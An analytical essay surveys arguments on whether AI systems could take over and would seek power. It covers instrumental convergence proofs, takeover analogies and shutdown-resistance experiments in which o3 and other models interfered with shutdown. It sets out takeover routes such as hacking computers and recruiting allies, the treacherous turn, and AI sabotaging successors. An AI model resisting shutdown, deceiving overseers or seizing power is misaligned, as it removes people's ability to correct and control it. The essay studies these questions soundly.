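In the same chapter, Bostrom argues that even human-level intelligence would be enough for a "wise singleton" to take over much of the accessible universe. He means an actor that is patient, careful about risks to its own survival, and free of opponents. The claim could make takeover look easier than it is, because an AI system attempting one would first have to get rid of its opponents.

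### Numbers instead of superintelligence

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems could overpower humanity without being superintelligent. Training a system takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so once somebody has trained a system with roughly human abilities, the same computing power could run several hundred million copies for a year.

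It is easy to see where a number like this comes from. Suppose that training takes 10^30 calculations and that a copy needs 10^14 a second to run. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so each copy uses about 3.15 × 10^21 calculations a year, and

10^30 ÷ (3.15 × 10^21) ≈ 317 million copies.

A population of that size, with a common aim and ordinary human skills, wouldn't need a brilliant trick. It could earn money, break into computers, recruit human allies and set up servers where its opponents couldn't reach them. Karnofsky argues that we would take a hostile country with hundreds of millions of capable inhabitants very seriously, whether or not any of them was a genius.

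The number of copies depends heavily on the assumptions. If training took 10^27 calculations and running a copy took as much computation as before, there would be 317,000 copies, which is closer to the staff of a large company than the population of a country.

This argument depends much less on self-improvement than Bostrom's does. Self-improvement only has to bring AI up to human level, which people could also do without it, and the rest of the AI's power comes from having enough chips to run many copies. But a chip owner who pays to run 300 million copies presumably has work for them, and would notice if they stopped doing it. The copies would have to pursue their own aim alongside that work, or find chips elsewhere. They would also have to act together. Copies of one model might find this easier than people do, but being identical doesn't guarantee that they would all turn against their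 owner.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, treats the amount of thinking that AI systems do as an empirical question. The systems probably can't take over the world if together they are slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann, but they probably can if they are as capable as a million human civilizations. Between those levels, the outcome depends partly on how much of their thinking serves their own goals rather than the jobs people gave them.

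Grace also applies the argument for AI takeover to corporations. A large corporation can do far more than any individual, it pursues goals that differ from the public's, and it seeks money and influence. Corporations cause real problems, but they haven't taken control of the future from everyone else. One reply is that corporations consist of people, who may refuse to take part in something terrible, while copies of an AI model might not refuse. This is a good reply, but it makes the danger depend on who does the work and not only on their total ability.

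### Capability without power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think arguments like Bostrom's wrongly start from intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they argue that AI's effects depend instead on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Human power has grown enormously over the last few thousand years, while human brains have stayed much the same. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the growth came from technology, including the tools and institutions that let people combine their abilities.

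Grace illustrates the same idea with Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Much of Bob's power came from the intelligence of all the people who lived between Alice and him. On this view, someone twice as clever as everybody else earns a larger share of the technology that everybody else can also buy, rather than getting technology that is twice as good.

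The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, occupied about a hundred thousand people for several years. Grace points out that having von Neumann on the project did not make it quick. She allows for exceptions. If the best mathematicians can solve problems only up to a certain difficulty, a machine slightly better than the best of them would be ahead of all of humanity at that task, because adding more mathematicians of the same ability might not help.

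Among people, higher intelligence seems to bring only moderate advantages. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected politicians are also smarter than average, but not by much. Perhaps people are too alike for us to learn much from the differences between them. Grace doubts this, because in chess, for instance, the gap between the best and worst players is large even compared with the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random. Still, nobody has observed people who exceed the rest of us by as much as Bostrom's system would.

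People who write about AI often define intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, objects that this would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin was no doubt competent, but he also had an army, a party and a secret police. A definition that counts their work as his intelligence makes it seem that intelligence automatically brings power, but that claim still needs evidence.

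Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can limit an AI system's power without limiting its ability. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that many of the limits lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. A better design doesn't give a medical program a licence to prescribe, for example, or make a hospital replace its equipment.

Critics rightly answer that AI can use tools too. AI agents already write and run programs, search the internet and operate other software. If tools and stored knowledge made people powerful, a system that has read most of what people have written and can use thousands of programs at once may be better placed than any person. Grace partly agrees. Her best guess is that AI systems would beat humans both at drawing on shared knowledge and at coordinating, but what they could do with these advantages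 would also depend on whether people employ them, listen to them, pay them and give them legal rights.

The reply about tools works best for tools that are free to copy. An AI agent can download a statistics package in seconds, but to use a factory it needs the owner's consent or a way to get around needing it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. Chess suggests that this comparison can become uninformative. For some years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a strong player with a good program could beat the program alone. As the programs improved, the person stopped adding anything. The pair can still play at least as well as the program, since the person can always play the move it recommends, but a person who only does that is no longer choosing the moves.

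The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the wider theory, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first giving it the right goals. The two sides disagree about time as well as ability. A company may take ten years to reorganize around a new technology, as factories did with electricity. That delay may protect people if a fast-improving system needs the company to reorganize, but not if it needs only one careless employee.

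Bostrom's argument has another gap, because an ability to modify the environment is "power to", which one party can gain without anyone else losing any. Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that most discussion tries to show that AI systems might seize vast amounts of power, but that this isn't enough to show that people would be disempowered. Showing that requires a separate argument, for instance that the AI would use its power against people or would need things they can't do without.

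### Limits on what any mind can predict

Bostrom's scenario relies on a plan that survives contact with the world, and some things may be impossible to predict however intelligent the planner is. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, worked through a simple case in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023). Each time the ball bounces off a round bumper, any uncertainty about its position grows by a factor of about five. After n bounces, an initial uncertainty of ε has become

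ε × 5^n.

Suppose the player knows the ball's position to within the width of an atom, about 10^-10 metres. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty is 10^-10 × 5^12 metres, or about 2.4 centimetres, which is roughly the width of the ball. Beyond this point, nobody can calculate which way the ball will go. Intelligence helps very little, because predicting each extra bounce requires a measurement five times as precise. A thousandfold improvement would add only about four bounces, and nobody can measure a ball's position much more finely than the width of an atom.

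Weather behaves similarly, so Grace doubts that AI could forecast it much further ahead than people can. If elections, markets and wars also magnify small differences, even the most intelligent planner may have to guess their outcomes.

The obvious reply is that a pinball player can do well without predicting 12 bounces, by watching the ball, using the flippers and aiming for the parts of the table where it behaves predictably. Steering something as it moves can be much easier than predicting where it will go. A competitor also doesn't need to be right about everything. A strong poker player can't foresee the cards, but still takes the weak players' money over a long evening. Some plans hardly depend on anything unpredictable, such as surrounding a city and waiting for its food to run out.

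These replies seem right to me as far as they go, except that the pinball player has to have a hand on the flippers.

An AI system can make predictions about people while cut off from them, but it needs continuing access to them to steer what they do. The less predictable people are, the more its influence depends on staying in contact with them.

Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* distinguish three limits on human performance. In chess the limit is computation, and machines can do far more of it. In medical research it is knowledge that nobody has yet, and in writing it is something intrinsic to the task. He thinks most tasks aren't like chess. In their essay, he and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple computer tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

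In the AI Futures Project's reply, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are close to the best possible score. Narayanan and Kapoor responded that they weren't talking about biological limits. They think trained teams with good data and tools already get nearly everything they can from the evidence. The evidence so far doesn't settle the disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tests, language models had overtaken the median member of the public by early 2026 but still trailed the best human forecasters. It would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view if the models caught up and then stopped improving, and refute it if they went well past the best human teams.

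### Apes and conquistadors

Bostrom's argument relies heavily on a comparison with other apes. Chimpanzees are stronger than we are, but their survival now depends largely on what people decide. He argues that if a modest difference in brains put them in this position, a machine with a much larger advantage could put us in the same one.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, replied that Bostrom had picked the one increase in brain size that suits his case, since much larger increases earlier in evolution brought no such power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer and a person to a person and a mouse. Davis asks whether they might be more like an elephant and a mouse.

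There is also some doubt about which human ability made the difference. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause. They did much better on social problems, above all at learning a solution by watching someone else. This fits the view that people became powerful by learning from one another and accumulating what they learned. Bostrom mentions cultural transmission too, but as a product of slightly better general faculties.

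This offers little reassurance, because if cultural learning explains human success, AI may have more of it than we do. An AI system can pass everything it has learned to a copy in minutes, while a human child needs years at school. The analogy with apes and humans is weaker in another respect. People build AI systems, own the hardware, and regularly decide whether to keep it running, whereas apes had no such control over the first humans.

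Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, looked for cases closer to a takeover. His essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) describes three small European forces that conquered large territories in the early 16th century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized several of the main Indian Ocean ports for Portugal. All three had better weapons and considerable diplomatic cunning, but their technological lead was not overwhelming, and at first they knew little about the places they were attacking. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force with a moderate advantage can sometimes take over a large part of the world quickly.

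Since the 1970s, historians have given much more weight to the Spaniards' native allies. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), stresses that these allies greatly outnumbered the Spaniards. The most important in Mexico were the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, who fought Cortés before they joined him. When the Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlan in 1520, he lost much of his army, and the Tlaxcalans took in the survivors. He returned the next year with fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of allies. Smallpox had already ravaged the city.

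Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war between Atahualpa and his half-brother Huáscar. Pizarro's men captured the emperor Atahualpa without a large native army, and this part of the story best supports Kokotajlo's argument. But they had native help in holding the country. The Peruvian historian Waldemar Espinoza Soriano published records in which leaders of the Huanca, a people under Inca rule, listed the food, porters and fighters they had given the Spaniards.

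The allies' role counts only partly against the analogy, because finding a divided enemy and recruiting one side is a strategic skill that a clever AI system might also have. The Tlaxcalans and the Huanca had sensible reasons for helping, and their descendants still ended up under Spanish rule. But Cortés did not create the hatred between Tlaxcala and the Aztecs, and he didn't bring smallpox on purpose. After readers pressed him on disease, Kokotajlo added that his conclusion holds at least in times of chaos and disruption.

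He also chose three successes. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez, with the same kinds of weapons as Cortés, marched into Florida with about 300 men, only four of whom eventually reached Mexico. Counting such failures would give a better idea of how much the successes owed to the conquerors' advantages and how much to the situation they found, though it wouldn't show that a takeover is impossible.

### Which premises could be tested

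Bostrom's argument requires that skill at AI research carry over into skill at dealing with people, or at least let a system build that skill with little data and computing. A laboratory could test this by improving a model only at AI research and then measuring how well it plans, negotiates and forecasts. If these abilities also improve, the result supports Bostrom's claim about indirect reach. If they don't, the laboratory could have the model train a successor that has them, and record how much data and computing it uses.

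Bostrom's argument also requires that greater ability lets a system acquire assets without relying on anyone's generosity. Researchers could test this by giving a series of increasingly capable models the same small budget and permissions in a simulated economy, then comparing the assets each controls after a month. Bostrom's argument predicts that the amount will climb steeply with ability, while Narayanan and Kapoor's predicts that it will level off where the rules and the other participants set limits. The simulation would have to include people who can change the rules, since real exchanges and governments would be unlikely to let one trader take everything.

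Karnofsky's premise depends partly on how many copies of a model a company could run, which can be calculated from the number of chips the company has and the computing power each copy needs. It is harder to establish whether the copies would join forces against their owner, though studying small groups of agents can provide some evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds only if the outside limits on AI persist as its ability grows. Whether they persist depends on how readily companies give agents new permissions and whether people with AI tools keep up with AI working alone, both of which can be measured. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system for abilities that could have large effects in the world. They regard such abilities as necessary but not always sufficient for those effects. They also acknowledge that their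 whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement.

No experiment of this kind can establish what a system far more capable than today's would do. Bostrom gives one reason for caution, which he calls the treacherous turn. He argues that a weak system with bad goals has reason to behave well until it is strong enough to win. If he is right, both a safe system and a dangerous one that is still waiting should produce good test results.

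## Whether a self-improving system would seek power

A system would plan Bostrom's treacherous turn only if it wanted something that a takeover would bring. A program could have all six of Bostrom's superpowers and never use them against anyone. Anyone arguing that a very capable system would be dangerous therefore needs a reason to expect it to seek power without being asked.

### Means that suit almost any goal

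The usual reason to expect a self-improving system to seek power is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early and influential version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). One of his examples is a robot built only to play good chess. It would play no more chess if somebody switched it off, would play better with more computing power, and would neglect chess if somebody changed its goal to winning at draughts. So unless its designers take precautions, the robot has reasons to resist being switched off, to acquire hardware and to protect its goal, even though nobody programmed it to value survival or property.

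The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) also includes self-improvement among the common instrumental goals, because an agent that improves itself gets better at achieving whatever goal it has. On this account, the drive to improve oneself and the drive for power both come from planning toward a goal, and neither produces the other. A self-improvement loop can also run without either drive. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its code because researchers programmed it to.

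Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), combined instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. For example, a highly intelligent system could want only to make paperclips. If the thesis is right, self-improvement wouldn't correct a bad goal, because greater intelligence would help the system make paperclips without giving it a reason to stop.

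His statement of instrumental convergence starts with the claim that certain things, such as survival and resources, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Most of the later argument is about that inference, but Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the first claim depends on what "promoting" a goal means. More money may raise the robot's chances of playing good chess compared with having none, but not compared with spending the same time practising chess.

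### Carlsmith's premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built instrumental convergence into a longer argument in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists its six premises, all of which concern the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
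3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems of this kind than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will scale up until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. His 2021 figures were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, so the whole argument came to

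0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

None of the six premises mentions self-improvement. It could make the first more likely to be true, by producing powerful systems sooner, and the fifth, by putting a system further ahead of the people trying to stop it. The fourth premise depends on the systems' goals, but it only requires that some of them seek power. If companies deployed 100 misaligned systems and each had an independent 1% chance of seeking power, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. But one power-seeking system is much easier to stop than 100, so defending the fourth premise this way makes the fifth harder to defend.

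### A theorem about keeping options open

Omohundro and Bostrom argued in words. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a related claim for a simplified world. In that world, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function, which represents its goal, gives every state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for moving that collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

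power of state s = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over goals of (best achievable value from s − reward of s)

Here γ (gamma) is a discount rate between 0 and 1. A reward one step later counts γ times as much as a reward now. The formula subtracts the reward of s itself because the agent is already there and can't affect it. The fraction in front turns a total over all future steps into an amount per step. For example, an agent that moves to an outcome worth r and stays there forever collects γr + γ²r + γ³r and so on, which adds up to γr/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives r, the reward per step.

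Suppose the agent stands in front of two doors. The first leads to a single outcome, A. The second leads to a hall from which the agent can choose any of three outcomes, B, C or D. Each outcome is permanent. Nobody knows the agent's goal, so we draw a value for each outcome independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best. Three of them are behind the second door, so the best outcome is there for 3/4 of goals.

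The expected value behind the first door is 1/2, the average of one draw. Behind the second door the agent takes the best of three draws. The chance that all three are below x is x³, so the chance that the best exceeds x is 1 − x³. Adding this up for x from 0 to 1 gives an expected best value of

1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

By this definition, the hall behind the second door has a power of 3/4 and outcome A has a power of 1/2. If A stands for being shut down, avoiding shutdown is better for most goals, even though no goal in the example is about survival.

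The result also holds without a uniform draw. If any four different values are assigned to the outcomes in all 24 possible orders, the highest value lands behind the second door in 18 of them. Turner and colleagues' proof uses the same kind of swapping. Whenever a goal favours A, exchanging A's value with B's gives a goal that favours the second door, so at least half of such goals must favour the door with more options. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised this to at least three-quarters for a small environment with one shutdown state and three others. They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, where a living player can reach a vast number of other states, perhaps one goal in a million would favour dying at once.

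The two-door example has only one agent. Walking through the second door gives it more to choose from, but doesn't make anyone do anything or take anything from anyone. B, C and D could be three books. The theorem is about "power to", and it doesn't show that the agent has power over people in Weber's or Dahl's sense.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources to the detriment of others, but acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why such agents would disempower anyone. They also describe an environment in which going to the state with the most power is a detour for most goals.

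### Adding a second agent

One agent's options could reduce another's. Suppose that the four outcomes are plots of land and that a person also wants one, with values for the plots that are independent of the AI's. With all four plots free, the person's best option has an expected value of 4/5, by the same calculation as before. If the AI first takes the plot it values most, the person chooses from three, and the expected value falls to 3/4. If the AI finds a use for three plots and takes them, it falls to 1/2. In both cases the AI has determined part of what happens to the person without wishing to harm them.

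If the four outcomes were songs instead of plots of land, the person's figure would stay at 4/5 whatever the AI chose, because two listeners can play the same song. The conflict arises because the plots are scarce, and the AI can win only if nobody stops it from taking land.

Edouard Harris, co-founder of Gladstone AI, studied such interactions in simulation. He first measured Turner's quantity for a single agent on small grids, where it agreed well with intuition. He then added a second agent, so that one represented a human and the other an AI that learns much faster. Even when he drew the two agents' goals independently, positions that gave the AI more options tended to give the human fewer. He called this misalignment by default. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022) then examined larger grids and agents that physically get in each other's way.

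Unlike Turner's theorem, these simulations include a person who can lose power. Their results also depend heavily on the set-up. On a grid, the human can't fence off an area, sue the AI or unplug it. In the plots example, a law reserving two plots for people would keep the person's figure at 2/3 or above, even if the AI wanted everything.

### From useful to pursued

Thorstad separates three claims that writers on instrumental convergence often treat as one. The weakest is that power would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents would pursue power. The argument for catastrophe needs the strongest claim, that many of them would pursue it so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. For example, Thorstad says money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because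 he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law.

Gallow similarly argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that something useful may not be worth pursuing. He says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail.

A self-improving system might be different, since it may become so capable that failure is unlikely. A little arithmetic shows how far this reply goes. Let G be what the agent would gain from a successful bid for power, L what it would lose if the bid failed, and p the chance of success. Let C be the harm that the bid would do to other things the agent values, even if it succeeded. The bid is worth making when

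pG − (1 − p)L − C > 0.

If G = 10, L = 40 and C = 0, the bid is worth making only if p is above 0.8. A system that raises its chance of success from 0.1 to 0.9 by improving itself will therefore start trying, even though its goal hasn't changed. But if C = 12, the bid isn't worth making even when success is certain. Thorstad's refusal to rob the bank is an example of this.

Both sides can therefore be right about different agents. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that the claim that power is a convergent goal has some truth but may predict little, because one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. He finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. That fits the arithmetic, since a very high p removes the term for failure, though it leaves the cost, C.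 Gallow warns against assuming that costs must be low for a superintelligence, because a cost is something the agent doesn't want, and under the orthogonality thesis we can't infer what an agent wants from its intelligence.

Gallow also tested instrumental convergence directly. He imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia, gave every possible state of the world a number for how much she desires it, and drew these desires at random. He then asked which acts a perfectly rational Sia would be more likely to choose than chance would suggest. He found three biases:

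- towards acts that leave less to chance
- towards keeping her present desires
- towards acts that give her more choices later

He found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as quickly as possible, stopping to improve herself or acquire resources would delay the delivery. The biases he did find are modest. With ten acts to choose from, a bias towards one of them means only that Sia is more than 10% likely to choose it.

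In reply to comments, Gallow described two opposing effects on whether Sia would choose a step that opens up more options, a preference that resembles a preference for power. More of Sia's possible plans begin with such a step, which favours it, but those plans also leave more to chance, which counts against them. He couldn't say which effect would be stronger in a given decision.

Gallow's method assumes that every set of desires is as likely as any other, but nobody builds AI systems by picking their desires at random. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the question of how goals are distributed by treating people's ability to override a system as a hindrance to any agent that persists in pursuing its goal, whatever the goal is. This answers part of Gallow's objection, but the paper concedes that the size of the hindrance remains open. A small hindrance may not be worth removing.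 Most employees, for example, would find work easier if their managers couldn't overrule them, but very few do anything drastic about it.

### Counting goals and training them

One of Thorstad's objections to Turner's theorem is about how it counts outcomes. Thorstad replaces the shutdown outcome with Dreamland, a place that an agent can never leave and that contains many harmless states, such as counting different sheep. If the first door in the two-door example now leads to 1,000 of these states and the second still leads to three, then by the earlier reasoning the best outcome lies in Dreamland for 1000/1003 of goals, or about 99.7%.

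If that reasoning is sound, designers could make most dangerous agents harmless by giving them sheep to count. But if a clever agent would see that the sheep are much alike, we can't predict much about its behavior from the number of states available to it, and the original argument about shutdown loses its force too.

A defender of the theorem can reply that we should count only differences an agent is likely to care about. People train AI systems to get results in the world, such as working software or satisfied customers, and shutdown ends a system's influence on all of these at once. This reply seems reasonable, but it relies on a substantive assumption about what AI systems will want, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need no such assumption.

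Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about an agent's actual goal from the goals it might have had. Someone who likes helping old ladies across the road and hates robbing them could in principle have had those values reversed, but it doesn't follow that this nearly happened. Adding murder and blackmail to the list of possible acts creates many more bad sets of values without making the person any more likely to have one.

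Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár had already tried to bring the theorem closer to real training. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), they considered only the goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. Those rewards don't settle how the agent values situations it has never met, so the counting argument can still apply to those values. Under simplifying assumptions, including that the agent learns one of these goals, they proved that it is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Turner and Tadepalli showed that the tendency doesn't require perfect optimization. It can also appear in less capable decision procedures if changing the goal can redirect them towards many different outcomes. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents this as the step from ideal agents to learned ones.

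The proof about trained agents still assumes that training gives no hint about the values it leaves open. This assumption fits language models poorly, because even a model that has never faced shutdown has been trained on a great deal of text about it, and about why people might want to shut a machine down. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. In the original example, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the system gives everyone tumours in order to test treatments. GPT-4o refused to consider this and gave moral reasons. Its response is good evidence that the model interprets the instruction humanely, but much weaker evidence about how a later model would act after months of training that rewarded results.

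It is also unclear whether today's systems have goals of the required kind. Turner himself argues in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reward shapes what an agent does during training but need not become what the agent wants. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that accounts of instrumental convergence assume a single optimizer with one overriding goal, whereas a language model picks among plausible continuations of a conversation. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving* (2025) gave the example of an AI agent told to speed up some code for a graphics chip. The agent will reorder operations and write tests, but it is very unlikely to investigate whether somebody will use the code to train a rival.

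This may change as people give agents longer tasks. An agent that runs a business for a year has to pursue an aim through many obstacles, and companies will pay more for one that does. If developers train agents to persist in this way, the agents will look more like those in the theory. But that change would result from what customers and developers want. A self-improvement loop that made a model better at short coding tasks would not necessarily have the same effect.

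### Reasons to refuse self-improvement

If instrumental convergence is right, a capable agent should want both to improve itself and to keep its present goal. These aims can conflict. People worry that they can't control a more intelligent successor, and an AI system considering whether to build one may face the same problem.

The economist Joshua Gans modeled this in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). The model begins with an economy without property rights, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. People differ in strength, from 0 to 1. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips starts with no strength and no resources, but it can spend resources on becoming stronger. It chooses the strength y that leaves it with the most resources after subtracting what it spends to reach that strength.

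Suppose that people hold 10 units in total, spread evenly, and that the AI uses up 4y units to reach strength y. It takes 10y units, for a net gain of 6y. This is largest at y = 1, so the AI takes everything. If reaching strength y used up 10y² units instead, the net gain would be 10y − 10y², which is largest at y = 1/2, so the AI would leave the stronger half of humanity alone. In this example, the AI seeks power only because power lets it make more paperclips.

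Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on another AI with a specialized goal, and that becoming more powerful requires a specialist in gaining power. The paperclip AI never switches on such a specialist, because the specialist would be stronger and would take its resources, leaving it with no paperclips. It does switch on AIs that research better ways to make paperclips, since they have no power to take anything. In this model, a self-improving AI gets better at its job but stays weak, and has to get resources through trade.

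The paperclip AI might try to design a specialist AI that hands over whatever it acquires. Gans replies that the specialist would have a reason to keep acquiring more, because it could never be certain that its job was done and being switched off is irreversible. The paperclip AI would then have the same problem controlling the specialist that humans have controlling an AI.

Gans acknowledges that his conclusion depends on the assumption that improvement requires a separate AI. If a system can edit its own code and commit its improved self to the old goal, the control problem returns and the AI takes everything. This exception is important because the Darwin Gödel Machine and most of its successors work by editing themselves.

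Peter Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that even a system that edits only itself can't be sure its goal will survive. He imagines an AI trained with rewards for making paperclips. It always made them by bending metal during training, so it came to value bending metal. It then retrains itself with exactly the same rewards, but the new version discovers that casting paperclips is faster and comes to value casting. The new version is better at making paperclips, but it is a failure by the old version's standards. Salib uses words like "fear" for AI systems, but says readers can take them as metaphors for how the systems would act.

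According to Salib, the outcome depends on the order in which AI systems gain three abilities: recognizing this risk, improving themselves, and making an improved version keep the old goal. He expects them to arrive in that order, because most people can understand the risk, few can improve the best AI, and nobody yet knows how to do the third. AI systems would then reach roughly human level and decline to improve themselves further, which would give people time to solve alignment first.

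*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, questions whether a rational agent must protect its goals. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. If they are right, Salib's systems could let their goals change and still be rational. Gallow found a bias towards keeping one's desires, so this point remains in dispute.

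Even an agent that protects its goal might accept the risk that improving itself would change that goal. Suppose it has a 20% chance of achieving its goal as it is, and an improved version that kept the goal would have a 90% chance. Improving is then the better bet if the goal's chance of surviving is above 0.2/0.9, or about 22%, provided that a version with a different goal would be no worse for the agent than failure. An agent that already has an 80% chance of success has more to lose, so the goal would need about an 89% chance of surviving. Salib mentions that developers tend to stop running old models when they have better ones. That makes an agent's present chance of success low, which strengthens the case for taking the risk.

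The risk to a system's goals also depends on the size of the change. Adding a tool that shows part of a file, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, leaves the language model untouched and puts its goals at little risk. Retraining the whole model risks much more. A cautious system could make many small, safer changes and still become considerably more capable. Salib accepts that faster hardware would be a relatively safe improvement, though he thinks even this might alter a system's priorities.

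Developers can also order the improvement. Salib concedes that people could push AI to superhuman levels without self-improving systems. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter said that if models can improve themselves, their makers will have them do it. Another said that if 99 agents out of 100 refused, the hundredth would build the successor. Anthropic already gives Claude much of the work of developing new models. Competition adds pressure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that striving to be first could lead countries to lower their safety standards, and they count losing control of AI among the dangers.

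Salib also suggests that AI systems afraid of their successors might stop people from building them, by corrupting data, adding bugs or damaging hardware. A system that did this would be overriding its developers' decisions, which is a form of power over people. So the same fear that makes a system refuse to improve itself could also make it seek power.

### Experiments on shutdown and scarce resources

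Since 2025, researchers have looked for signs of these tendencies in language models. In the best-known experiment, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, gave models a series of simple mathematics problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that the computer would shut down before they had finished. They were able to interfere with the shutdown, though nobody had asked them to.

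OpenAI's o3 interfered with a shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. With an added instruction to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) extended the tests to more models and many wordings. Some combinations of model and wording produced interference in up to 97% of runs, while other models hardly ever interfered. The rates varied greatly with the instruction's wording and placement.

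Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a different explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had received conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent this. The reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested it was trying to complete its task. When the researchers stated clearly that allowing the shutdown mattered more, the models they tested stopped interfering with it. Palisade then ran more tests with clearer instructions and reported that some models, including o3 and xAI's Grok 4, still sometimes interfered.

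A model that resists shutdown only because it wants to finish its sums is consistent with instrumental convergence. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off for the same sort of reason. It matters more whether a model would continue when it knew that its user wanted it to stop. The experiments with clear instructions come closest to testing this, and they produced much less resistance, though they didn't always eliminate it.

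Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit Survival Instinct?*, put models in a simulated landscape where each agent used energy as it acted and died when it ran out. Agents could gather energy, share it, reproduce or attack one another, and the researchers didn't instruct them to survive. When energy was plentiful, they often shared it and reproduced. Under extreme scarcity, the strongest models attacked others in over 80% of cases. In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. Every agent complied at first, but compliance fell to 33% when the route crossed a deadly zone.

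These agents behaved as though they valued survival. But the set-up closely resembles a survival game, and language models are trained on many descriptions of how people play such games. A model could produce the same attacks by continuing a familiar story about scarcity, with no lasting interest in its own existence. Researchers could help separate these explanations by presenting the same choices as ordinary office work, with nothing to suggest a game.

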